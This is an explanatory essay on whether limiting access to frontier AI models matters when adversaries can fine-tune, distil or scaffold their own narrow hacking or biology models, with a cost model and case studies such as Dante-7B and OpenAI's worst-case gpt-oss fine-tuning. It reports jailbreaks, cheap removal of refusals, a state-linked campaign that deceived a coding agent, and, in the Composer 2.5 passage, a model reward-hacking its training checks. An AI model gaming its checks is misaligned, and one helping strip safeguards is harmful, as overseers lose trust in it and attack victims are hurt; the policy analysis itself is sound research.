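# Does restricting access to frontier AI matter if adversaries can train their own narrow models?

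## The models, the routes and the actors

Access restrictions on frontier AI are limits that companies and governments set on who may use the most capable AI models, or on what they may use them for. The restrictions are mainly meant to prevent misuse, since a model that finds software flaws for people who repair them will find the same flaws for people who want to break in. Critics answer that a well-resourced adversary does not need the restricted model because it can build a smaller one for the one harmful task it wants done.

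A state hacking unit might want Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept off general sale because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. If the unit asks for access and Anthropic refuses, its commanders have to work out how much their own tool would cost, how good it would be and how long they can manage without one.

A Chinese think-tank representative pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report. Anthropic refused, and American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. In June the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology presented its own flaw-finding tool, Tulongfeng. The company's founder,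 Zhou Hongyi, conceded in AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Chinese models still trailed by 20 to 30 per cent in base capability, but said that China "cannot afford to wait" for them to catch up.

360's project began before the refusal, so the refusal cannot have caused it, though it may still affect how well the project does. Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the company already claimed to have found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, and 李 (2026), in *让Agent挖漏洞*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews, traces the work back two years.

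### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the end of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "general-purpose" if it can perform a wide variety of tasks.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so people can use the model only through the developer or a licensed host. Customers reach OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, for instance, through OpenAI or Amazon's cloud. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 (June 2026). The lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models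 for hacking skill, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for GLM-5.2 at four to seven months.

The computing used in a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months.

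Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of chosen data or tasks. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reports that OpenAI produced GPT-5.4-Cyber by fine-tuning GPT-5.4 for defensive security work. Distillation is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. For example, a developer might give a strong model a hundred thousand programming problems and train a weaker model on its answers.

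A scaffold is software that feeds a model material, gives it tools and checks its output. 李 says 360's scaffold supplies its models with security knowledge, coordinates several at once and tests each suspected flaw in a sealed environment.

In computer security, an exploit is working code that turns a software flaw into an attack, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

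### Four things called a bespoke narrow model

A specialist model is built or adapted to do one narrow kind of task well. An adversary's "bespoke narrow model" can mean any of four things, which differ most in how much they depend on someone else's general model.

A team can train a model from scratch on one kind of data. Bengio and colleagues cite two such models from biology: Evo 2, trained on genomes, and CellFM, trained on readings of gene activity in 100 million human cells. Because the team does not build on an existing general model, it has to find the data, computing power and skill itself. The resulting model is useless for other kinds of data. For example, a model of genomes cannot read source code. Limits on frontier models do not directly affect this work, although the team may well use a general model to write its software.

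Fine-tuning an open-weight model borrows far more, because the builder downloads the entire general model, and only has to do so once. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that producing the weights requires a very resource-intensive training process, while changing a downloaded model's behaviour afterwards takes little money or effort. The original developer cannot recall the copy, and the builder does not have to ask permission to retrain it. The quality of the original model limits what the builder can achieve, because a small amount of extra training mostly sharpens abilities the model already has.

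A distilled student model learns from a stronger model's answers in bulk, so its builder needs access to the stronger model until the copying is finished. The builder usually also needs a weaker general model to train, which an open-weight release can supply. Access restrictions hinder distillation more than other ways of building a model because it depends on the stronger model. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* argues that once developers stop offering their flagship models to the public, trailing laboratories can no longer distil them and will struggle even to learn how they work. Cutting off access after the copying is finished is too late, because the student runs without the stronger model.

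The last possibility is to build a specialised system around general models without any further training, which is most of what 360 says it did. Zhou describes combining models with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. 李 reports the company's view that a model rated at about 80 points can perform at 90 inside a good scaffold, though the figures are not tied to any named test. Such a system uses a general model every time it runs, so the developer of a closed model can cut it off, but nobody can do so if the builder runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

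These categories overlap in practice. 360 also used some of its stored attack data to train specialist security models, so Tulongfeng is partly a scaffold and partly a set of adapted models.

### Other routes to the same capability

Building its own model is only one option for the hacking unit, and seldom the cheapest. It can also try to misuse a closed model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The operators, whom the company linked to the Chinese state, deceived a commercial coding agent about the purpose of the work and delegated an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical tasks to it. They had built a scaffold around the agent, so a "specialised system" can also run on a model that its builder has no right to use in that way. Adversaries can also use a false identity, a stolen login or access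 bought from an approved customer. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes an organisation's suspected access to Mythos, though Semafor could not identify the organisation or establish the channel. Misuse gives an adversary the best capability available, but on a machine that the developer controls and can monitor.

An actor who runs an open-weight model without modifying it avoids monitoring by the developer. AISI found that safeguards in recent open-weight models barely hindered its hacking tests. One attempt to hack a simulated corporate network, with an allowance of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. These are prices per attempt, whether or not it succeeds,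 and DeepSeek's model got less far than the other two. An actor who finds today's downloadable models too weak can also wait for the next ones.

An adversary who steals the weights of a closed frontier model has the model itself and, according to a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" it. Safeguards that depend on the developer's service no longer apply, though the thief still needs hardware to run the model. Stealing only the method behind a model gives the thief less. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, that a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without these resources might sell the recipe to an actor that has them.

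When a restriction closes one of these routes, an adversary turns to its next-best route, the easiest remaining way to get the same capability. Which route that is depends heavily on the adversary.

### Three tiers of actor

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five levels by the people, money and time they can put into one operation. Three tiers are enough for questions about building models. The table takes its figures for money, staff and time from the RAND levels, but its entries on computing power are rough descriptions.

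| | Major state programme | Smaller state or organised crime group | Small group or individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for one operation | up to $1 billion | $1 million to $10 million | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Skilled staff | about 1,000 | 10 to 100 | one, or a handful |
| Time it will spend | years | several months to a year | days to weeks |
| Computing power | large data centres at home | a modest cluster, or rented machines | a few machines, or rented time |

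RAND's budgets are for individual attempts to break into an organisation, not for training a model, and they understate what a major state can spend overall. The most cyber-capable nations can mount more than 100 operations a year at the $10 million level, which would cost over $1 billion if each used its full budget.

Organised criminal groups vary widely in size and revenue. In 2023, the security company Trend Micro classed criminal businesses as small (one to five people and under $500,000 in yearly revenue), medium (six to 49 people and up to $50 million) or large. Small businesses dominated the market and typically had a leader, a coder, a network administrator and someone in a support role. Most criminal groups therefore belong in the bottom tier, though a few have revenues that might exceed a small intelligence service's budget.

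Computing power separates the tiers more sharply than money does. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year. A smaller state cannot expect to train a frontier model. Even running a large open-weight model can take several AI chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each are too large for the memory of any single chip. Renting solves most of that problem for a small user. At AISI's price for GLM-5.2, the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to an amateur would pay for about twenty long attempts.

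The actors are harder to rank by patience. A major state can fund a project for years, but if it has a rival, a delay of some months may matter more to it than to a criminal who can keep exploiting old flaws. Zhou's complaint was about such a delay. He warned of "one-way transparency" if Americans could search Chinese software with a tool that China lacked.

### Kinds of access restriction

The most drastic restriction is to withhold a model from general release. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). This is meant to stop everyone else from using the model or collecting the answers they would need to distil it. It also gives defenders time to prepare while most attackers lack the capability. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* explains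 that the organisations on Anthropic's list, among them Amazon, Google and JPMorgan Chase, were to use that time to find and fix zero-days.

Vetting admits more people and tries to screen them. Under OpenAI's rules in late November 2026, a security worker could apply for a tier called Daybreak Blue, in which some models refuse fewer requests. Daybreak Red, which gives access to specialised cyber models, was for approved organisations, and the newest of those models, GPT-6 Cyber, needed a further approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and intended use, and forbids customers to resell access or share it with outsiders. These checks should stop an anonymous criminal, but they are a weaker barrier to a state that can set up a plausible front company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list front companies among the ways adversaries get at developers' secrets.

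Developers can instead give everyone access and block particular uses. Semafor reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos with guardrails against cybersecurity work. OpenAI combined blocking with vetting when it planned the wide release of its Astra model in September 2026. It kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Blocking is meant to stop ordinary users with bad intentions, but it fails against anyone who finds a jailbreak, a way to persuade or trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

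National limits restrict users by country and target foreign governments and the companies that might serve those governments. The American directive of June 2026 required a licence before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The rule was so hard to apply that the company switched the models off for everyone.

All four kinds of restriction depend on someone controlling the service through which people reach the model. The nearest equivalent for open-weight models is a licence that forbids certain uses, but a licence does not stop people from downloading the model. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

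## The argument against restriction and a test for it

If a military can ignore the licence on a model it has downloaded, refusing it a closed model may look pointless. Some critics go further and argue that access restrictions leave the world less safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. A well-resourced adversary can build a specialist model at a price it can bear.
2. That model does the harmful task as well as a frontier model would.
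3. The adversaries able to do the gravest harm are the ones who can build such a model, and they would choose to.
4. The delay and cost that restriction imposes on everyone else do not repay what it costs defenders.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes most of the case against restriction in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can make them more useful than closed models by stripping out their safety training and fine-tuning them for attack. In his view, restriction therefore denies attackers little, and defenders lose more because they outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He opposes keeping capable models from the public, but would still have developers monitor closed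 models and cut off abusers.

Saxe adds that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional methods. If so, a team denied frontier AI could fall back on methods that need no AI. But it could not break into every organisation at once, so it would still gain a good deal from a tool that reduced the work each break-in takes.

### Which premises matter for which actor

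For a major state, the argument depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. If the state's hacking unit can afford and is willing to build its own flaw-finding model, and that model is good enough, a refusal from Anthropic will not stop it. This conclusion does not require premise 4. The same premises have to hold for a smaller state or a large criminal group, but cost is a bigger obstacle for an actor with a few million dollars to spend on an operation.

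Premise 1 does not cover small groups and individuals, because they are not well resourced. A critic of restriction has to concede that it may stop some of them, and argue that this matters little because they cannot do the gravest harm (premise 3) and because stopping them burdens defenders too much (premise 4). If one person with a few thousand dollars could do catastrophic damage with a frontier model's help, premise 3 would be false, and the argument would fail even if states can build their own models.

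In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) grant that the typical attacker lacks the expertise to build an effective scaffold, so restriction holds such people back. But they argue that governments aim their policy on offensive AI at state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who do have the expertise. That is true of some restrictions, such as the American export directive, but developers who block particular uses have ordinary customers in mind. Riegler and colleagues themselves conclude that restricting models is necessary, though not sufficient.

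### Marginal risk

Judging any of these premises requires comparing the world with a restriction to the world without it. Researchers developed this comparison in the debate over open-weight models and called it marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A downloadable model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

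The method Kapoor and colleagues propose has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions made. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though this did not make them wrong.

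They also applied the method to two threats. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, since open models let people without expertise make pictures of a chosen victim. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, partly because attackers already had tools for this. They made the second judgment in February 2024, long before Mythos, and assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best flaw-finding tools. Anthropic limited access to Mythos to try to secure that advantage.

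To evaluate a restriction, we ask what refusing access takes away from people, given what they can still get, rather than what a release adds to what they already have. In this form, the method can test premises 1 to 3, but it cannot settle premise 4 because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it includes no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it.

Developers soon took up the idea. When OpenAI prepared to release open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers gave more weight than before to the harm a release would add beyond what existing technology already made possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they compared the new models with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all open-weight models from Chinese companies. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity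 of jailbreaks. According to Riegler and colleagues, a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time. The score therefore depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, finding the Log4Shell flaw before its disclosure would have given an attacker a major gain, but finding it today would give none.

Later critics object to this moving baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available. If every developer uses the second kind, each new model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes intolerable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations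 with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when judging their own. They warn that the least careful company could then set the standard for all. OpenAI's framework partly guards against this because the company promises to remain more protective than the competitor whose lapse it is responding to.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the objection with arithmetic: if ten companies each raise the risk by one per cent in a month, the total rises by about ten per cent. The remedy in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is to set a tolerable level of risk first and measure every addition against it. The objection also applies to the argument against restriction, because "they could get it elsewhere" may be true of each model individually and still be a poor reason to leave all of them unrestricted.

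### The cost test

The comparison can be put as a sum. Let m be the cost to an adversary of misusing the frontier model when nothing restricts access. Let d be the extra cost of getting past a restriction, for example by buying a false identity or spending weeks on jailbreaks. Let b be the cost of the next-best route to the same capability. An adversary who takes the cheapest route pays the smaller of m and b without the restriction, and the smaller of m + d and b with it. The restriction therefore adds:

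**min(m + d, b) − min(m, b)**

Suppose that the adversary values the result at v and goes ahead whenever v at least covers the cost. The restriction stops that adversary only if:

**min(m, b) ≤ v < min(m + d, b)**

Someone with a lower v would not have attacked in the first place, and someone with a higher v can still afford to.

Suppose m = $10,000, d = $200,000 and b = $60,000. Without the restriction, the cheapest route costs $10,000. Getting past the restriction would cost $210,000 in all, so the adversary pays $60,000 for the next-best route instead, which is $50,000 more than before. A criminal who expects to make $40,000 gives up, but a state that values the result at $5 million carries on, and the extra $50,000 is one per cent of that value. The table varies these invented figures one at a time.

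| Invented case | Cheapest route before | Cheapest route after | Cost added | Criminal, v = $40,000 | State, v = $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $10,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | stopped | not stopped |
| Weak restriction, d = $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | not stopped | not stopped |
| Cheaper substitute, b = $16,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 | $6,000 | not stopped | not stopped |
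| Equally good unrestricted rival, b = $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | nothing | not stopped | not stopped |

With the starting figures, a developer that tightened its checks until d reached $2 million would gain nothing, because no adversary has to pay more than b. Once a restriction is strong enough to push adversaries onto the next-best route, only changing the price of that route makes a difference.

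An adversary may come to need fewer resources to train its own model even if the restriction stays the same. A new open-weight release or cheaper computing may reduce what it needs, and a stronger adversary can do the same for a weaker one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, but that a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to run. Premise 1 can then become true, in effect, of people who could never have built a model themselves. This is hard to reverse because the release is permanent. A developer can delay these effects, however. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights.

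The table's last row bears on the dispute over marginal risk. Suppose two developers have equally capable models and neither restricts access. If one starts to, the adversary switches to the other's model and pays no more than before. If both do, the cost of the cheapest route rises to $60,000. Each developer could truthfully say that acting alone would achieve nothing, even though acting together would stop the criminal. Some competing models are nearly this close in capability. Riegler and colleagues cite an AISI evaluation from 30 April 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, in which another developer's model scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos scored 68.6 per cent. The calculation should therefore include all the restrictions a policy would impose, not just one company's.

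The cost comparison should also cover every use the adversary plans. A criminal who builds a tool for $60,000 and uses it for ten jobs pays $6,000 a job, plus running costs. If misusing an unrestricted frontier model would cost $10,000 a job, building the tool is cheaper as long as running costs stay below $4,000 a job. A restriction that stops someone planning one attack may therefore make no difference to someone planning many.

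Taking the smaller of two costs also means assuming that the adversary knows about both routes, can switch between them and gains nothing by combining them. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions. Criminals may not know which available model would serve them best, and moving from a closed service to a model they must run themselves can be expensive. Two models with different strengths may also do more harm together than either could alone. An adversary could use a frontier model for the hardest step and an open-weight one for the rest. Losing the frontier model would then hinder the adversary even though a partial substitute existed.

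### Delay, detection and secrecy

The calculation so far assumes that the state can buy a substitute. When a capability is new, there may be no substitute at any price, so b is undefined. In the invented case, the state would then pay $210,000 to get past the restriction. If no amount of money could get it past, even a rich state would have to wait. Premises 1 and 2 may therefore be false for a state this month but true next year.

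The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. If they fix a flaw in that time, later attackers can't exploit it on systems that have installed the fix. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions provide this kind of delay for particular products, but think they provide much less for AI hacking skill in general, which several developers' models reach at about the same time.

An adversary who moves from a closed model to an open-weight one escapes the developer's monitoring, which can reveal a good deal of misuse. Anthropic's 2026 report on the misuse of its models included 13,873 observations of malicious activity. When b is $16,000, the restriction costs the criminal another $6,000 but may make the criminal harder for defenders to detect. How much defenders lose depends on how well the monitoring works. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, looking for software flaws is not in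 itself misuse, so a developer may struggle to tell an attacker from a security researcher.

Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams would watch and block them there. For a spy agency, m, the expected cost of misusing the frontier model, should include the risk of exposure. If discovery would cost the agency the equivalent of $1 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, m rises from $10,000 to $110,000. The agency would then choose the $60,000 substitute whether or not the developer restricted access. But not every state operator is this cautious, as the espionage campaign run through Anthropic's coding agent showed.

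Premise 4 needs a further comparison because v is the attacker's gain, not the victims' loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a restriction stops 100 criminals a year who would each have made $40,000 and done $300,000 of damage. It prevents $30 million of damage a year, and is worth having if defenders lose less than that by going without the model. If b then falls to $16,000, all 100 criminals can afford to attack again. The benefit disappears, but defenders still lose by going without the model until someone lifts the restriction.

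## The cost of building a harmful specialist model

Premise 1 is that adversaries can afford to build a specialist model. Most who want one will start from an open-weight model, so the premise depends on the cost of fine-tuning. Training a model to stop refusing requests costs very little, while training it to do something it cannot yet do costs from about a hundred dollars to millions.

### Unlocking and teaching

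Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and unlocking a model means removing those refusals. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that researchers unlocked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, for less than $500 of computing.

Unlocking a model lets it apply what it already knows to requests it used to refuse, without adding any skill. Test scores can make this look like a gain in skill, because a refusal and a wrong answer both earn zero. In the 2025 study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. The released model scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After training that removed the refusals and also aimed to improve its biology, it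 beat OpenAI's rough estimate of an expert's score. OpenAI attributed the gains partly to removing the refusals and partly to the biology training. The original model had never refused on OpenAI's hacking tests, so unlocking it made no difference there.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through the developer's own service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning weakened the safety training of both OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2. It concludes that limiting only the release of weights does not address the underlying weakness. But a developer that sells fine-tuning, unlike one that publishes its weights, can inspect the data its customers submit and close their accounts.

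An adversary with an unlocked open-weight model can use all of its capabilities. If the restricted frontier model can do more, the adversary has to train the missing capabilities into its own model.

### Automatic checking

A builder can teach a model by example or by practice. Teaching by example means collecting good solutions to a task and training the model to produce similar ones, but for harmful tasks there may be few solutions to collect. Teaching by practice, which researchers call reinforcement learning, means letting the model attempt the task many times and adjusting its parameters to make what it did in successful attempts more likely. This doesn't require worked solutions, but someone or something has to grade every attempt.

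The cost of training a specialist model depends largely on the cost of marking its attempts. If a model is learning to write programs that sort a list, a computer can run each attempt on some test lists in a fraction of a second, so marking 100,000 attempts costs almost nothing.

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to gain administrator rights on a Linux test machine from an ordinary user's account. A program can check whether each attempt succeeded. The version they kept had practiced for 300 rounds of at least 80 attempts each, or at least 24,000 attempts in total, and its whole training cost about $121. If an expert had marked those attempts for $20 each, the marking alone would have cost at least $480,000.

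Laboratory work is much harder to mark. If each experiment took a week and cost $500, running 24,000 would cost $12 million and take more than four and a half years in a laboratory that could run 100 at a time. A builder can instead use written questions with known answers, as OpenAI did in its study, but a correct answer does not show that the experiment would work.

*Training Specialist Models*, by the security company Outflank, lists what makes a task suitable for training a specialist model and credits the list to the OpenAI researcher Jason Wei. People have to agree on what a good solution is. Each check should take seconds, many checks should be able to run at once, and the score should closely follow the real quality of the work. Ideally, the check can also rank partial successes, so that the model learns from near misses. Many programming and computer security tasks meet most of these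 conditions, and sometimes the checking program already exists. *ExploitBench* (2026), which measures how far models get in turning flaws into exploits, notes that developers increasingly use such tests as rewards in training. A group that publishes an automatic test to help others measure a danger may therefore save an adversary the work of writing one.

Automatic checking makes a skill cheap to train only if the starting model can already do the task occasionally, because training works by rewarding successful attempts. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the builder gets a success to reward every thousand attempts on average. At one success in ten million, each success takes ten thousand times as much computing.

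Researchers disagree about how far practice can take a model beyond what it could already do. Normann and colleagues cite earlier findings that practice mostly amplifies behaviour the model learned in its original training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence that large-scale practice does more. When Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trained its coding model this way, both the average attempt and the best of several attempts improved. If practice had only made the model more consistent, the best of several attempts should have stayed about the same.

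Practice through reinforcement learning is also a poor way to teach facts. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a security model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores on two tests of threat analysis by 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points, but on two tests of security knowledge, one score fell by 2.4 points and the other rose by only 0.5. A builder whose starting model lacks the necessary knowledge has to find text that contains it and train the model on that text.

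A model can learn to pass the checks on its work without doing the task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the company deleted a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. In one case, the model found a leftover file that recorded part of the deleted code and worked backwards from it. Cursor had to monitor the training to catch such shortcuts. An adversary has the same problem and needs skilled people to solve it.

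### Dante-7B

Outflank sells tools for authorised attack exercises. In August 2025 it presented Dante-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write code that a commercial security product would miss. Training took 13 hours and then another 56 on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, for a total of 552 chip-hours. Kyle Avery, who did the work, said he spent about three months on it and $1,500 to $1,600 on training, according to Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*. The training cost works out to a little under $3 per chip-hour.

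Slightly more than 8 per cent of Dante-7B's attempts produced working code that the product did not flag at all. Windows Central reports that Anthropic's Claude succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1, which is about a hundred times the size of Dante-7B, succeeded about 1.1 per cent of the time.

Even an 8 per cent success rate is useful, because each attempt costs a fraction of a cent. If the attempts were independent, eight of them would give a 49 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92⁸). Repetition also helps general models. Eight attempts with R1 would produce at least one success about 8.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single attempt with Dante-7B. On this measure, the specialist saved its user roughly seven attempts out of eight. That saving matters more when failure is risky, as it is for an attacker inside someone else's network, where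 a single alert can end the operation.

The comparison favours the specialist, since Dante-7B was trained against the same product that Outflank tested it on and the general models were not. The result may not carry over to other products, or to the same product after an update. The general models also dated from early 2025, and Anthropic, DeepSeek and others have since replaced them. However, Avery stopped training because of the cost while the model was still improving, so the method could probably have exceeded 8 per cent.

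*Training Specialist Models*, the abstract of a conference talk by Avery, describes an opportunity for smaller teams and independent researchers in the niche tasks that the major providers restrict. Outflank goes further, concluding that people could train such a model without knowing how to do the task themselves. They may not need the skill itself, which the model acquired by practice, but the project still needed someone who understood both security and model training. Avery is a senior specialist in offensive security, and it took him three months. If such a person costs an employer $200,000 a year, his time was worth about $50,000, more than thirty times the cost of the computing, and halving the price of chips would have saved less than $1,000.

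### Who paid for the computing

The computing cost so little because Outflank did only a tiny part of it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. If the run achieved 40 per cent of that, which is a fairly generous assumption, Dante-7B's training took:

**552 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP**

Outflank started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the computing in such a model goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token, and four to work out how each parameter should change. Alibaba's model has about 7.6 billion parameters. Its pretraining covered about 23.5 trillion tokens, of which 18 trillion went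 into the general Qwen2.5 model and 5.5 trillion, mostly code, into the programming version. That gives:

**6 × 7.6 × 10⁹ × 23.5 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

Outflank's share of the total was therefore about 0.08 per cent. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, it would still be below 1 per cent. The amount of computing Outflank used was also far below the levels at which AI laws begin to impose duties.

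At Outflank's price per chip-hour, the computing for Alibaba's model would have cost about $2 million, excluding data, salaries and failed runs. Based on RAND's budgets, a smaller state or a large criminal group could afford that, though the criminal group would also need people who know how to pretrain a model. An individual with a few thousand dollars could not have afforded the training. Dante-7B was cheap to build because Alibaba had published its model, and restricting closed models does not raise that cost.

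Building on a free model can still leave the builder to pay for most of the computing. Cursor built its coding specialist, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, only about a quarter of the computing in the finished model came from the Kimi base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing to specialise the model as Moonshot AI had used to build the original. As a share of the finished model's total computing, Cursor's contribution was roughly a thousand times Outflank's.

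Cursor had a much more ambitious goal than Outflank, which wanted a model that could write one kind of program and accepted failure in more than nine attempts out of ten. Cursor wanted its model to do the whole job of a software engineer about as well as the best general models. It first continued the pretraining on a large collection of code, then had the model practise on realistic programming jobs. The resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from 47.9 for Cursor's previous model. Cursor called the result comparable to state-of-the-art systems. The company has since begun to train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing in total.

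Composer 2 supports premise 1 for adversaries with a lot of money. Its developer had no frontier model of its own but came close to the frontier in one field by starting from open weights. However, Composer 2 cost far more than Dante-7B. Searching large, unfamiliar programs for flaws draws on much of what a software engineer knows, so the cost of a specialist that matched Mythos at this task might be closer to Composer 2's than to Dante-7B's.

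### OpenAI's worst-case test

In their study of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at most several million dollars. They assumed it could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then carried out the adversary's training themselves, using the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

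The researchers produced one version for biology and one for hacking, and trained both mainly by practice. The biology version learned to search the web while working through specialised questions. The hacking version practised on 264 puzzles like those security students solve in competitions. The researchers compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an adversary might get by jailbreaking it, and also tested three open-weight Chinese models.

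The extra training helped in biology. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, although on most tests a rival already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added training material for that weakness.

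The hacking version hardly improved. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several next steps, but nothing added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them.

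They attributed most of the failures to problems that had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising ideas. It had already been trained extensively to work independently, and training on a few hundred puzzles did not fix these problems. The gains in biology had come largely from removing refusals and adding web search, neither of which helped with hacking.

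According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

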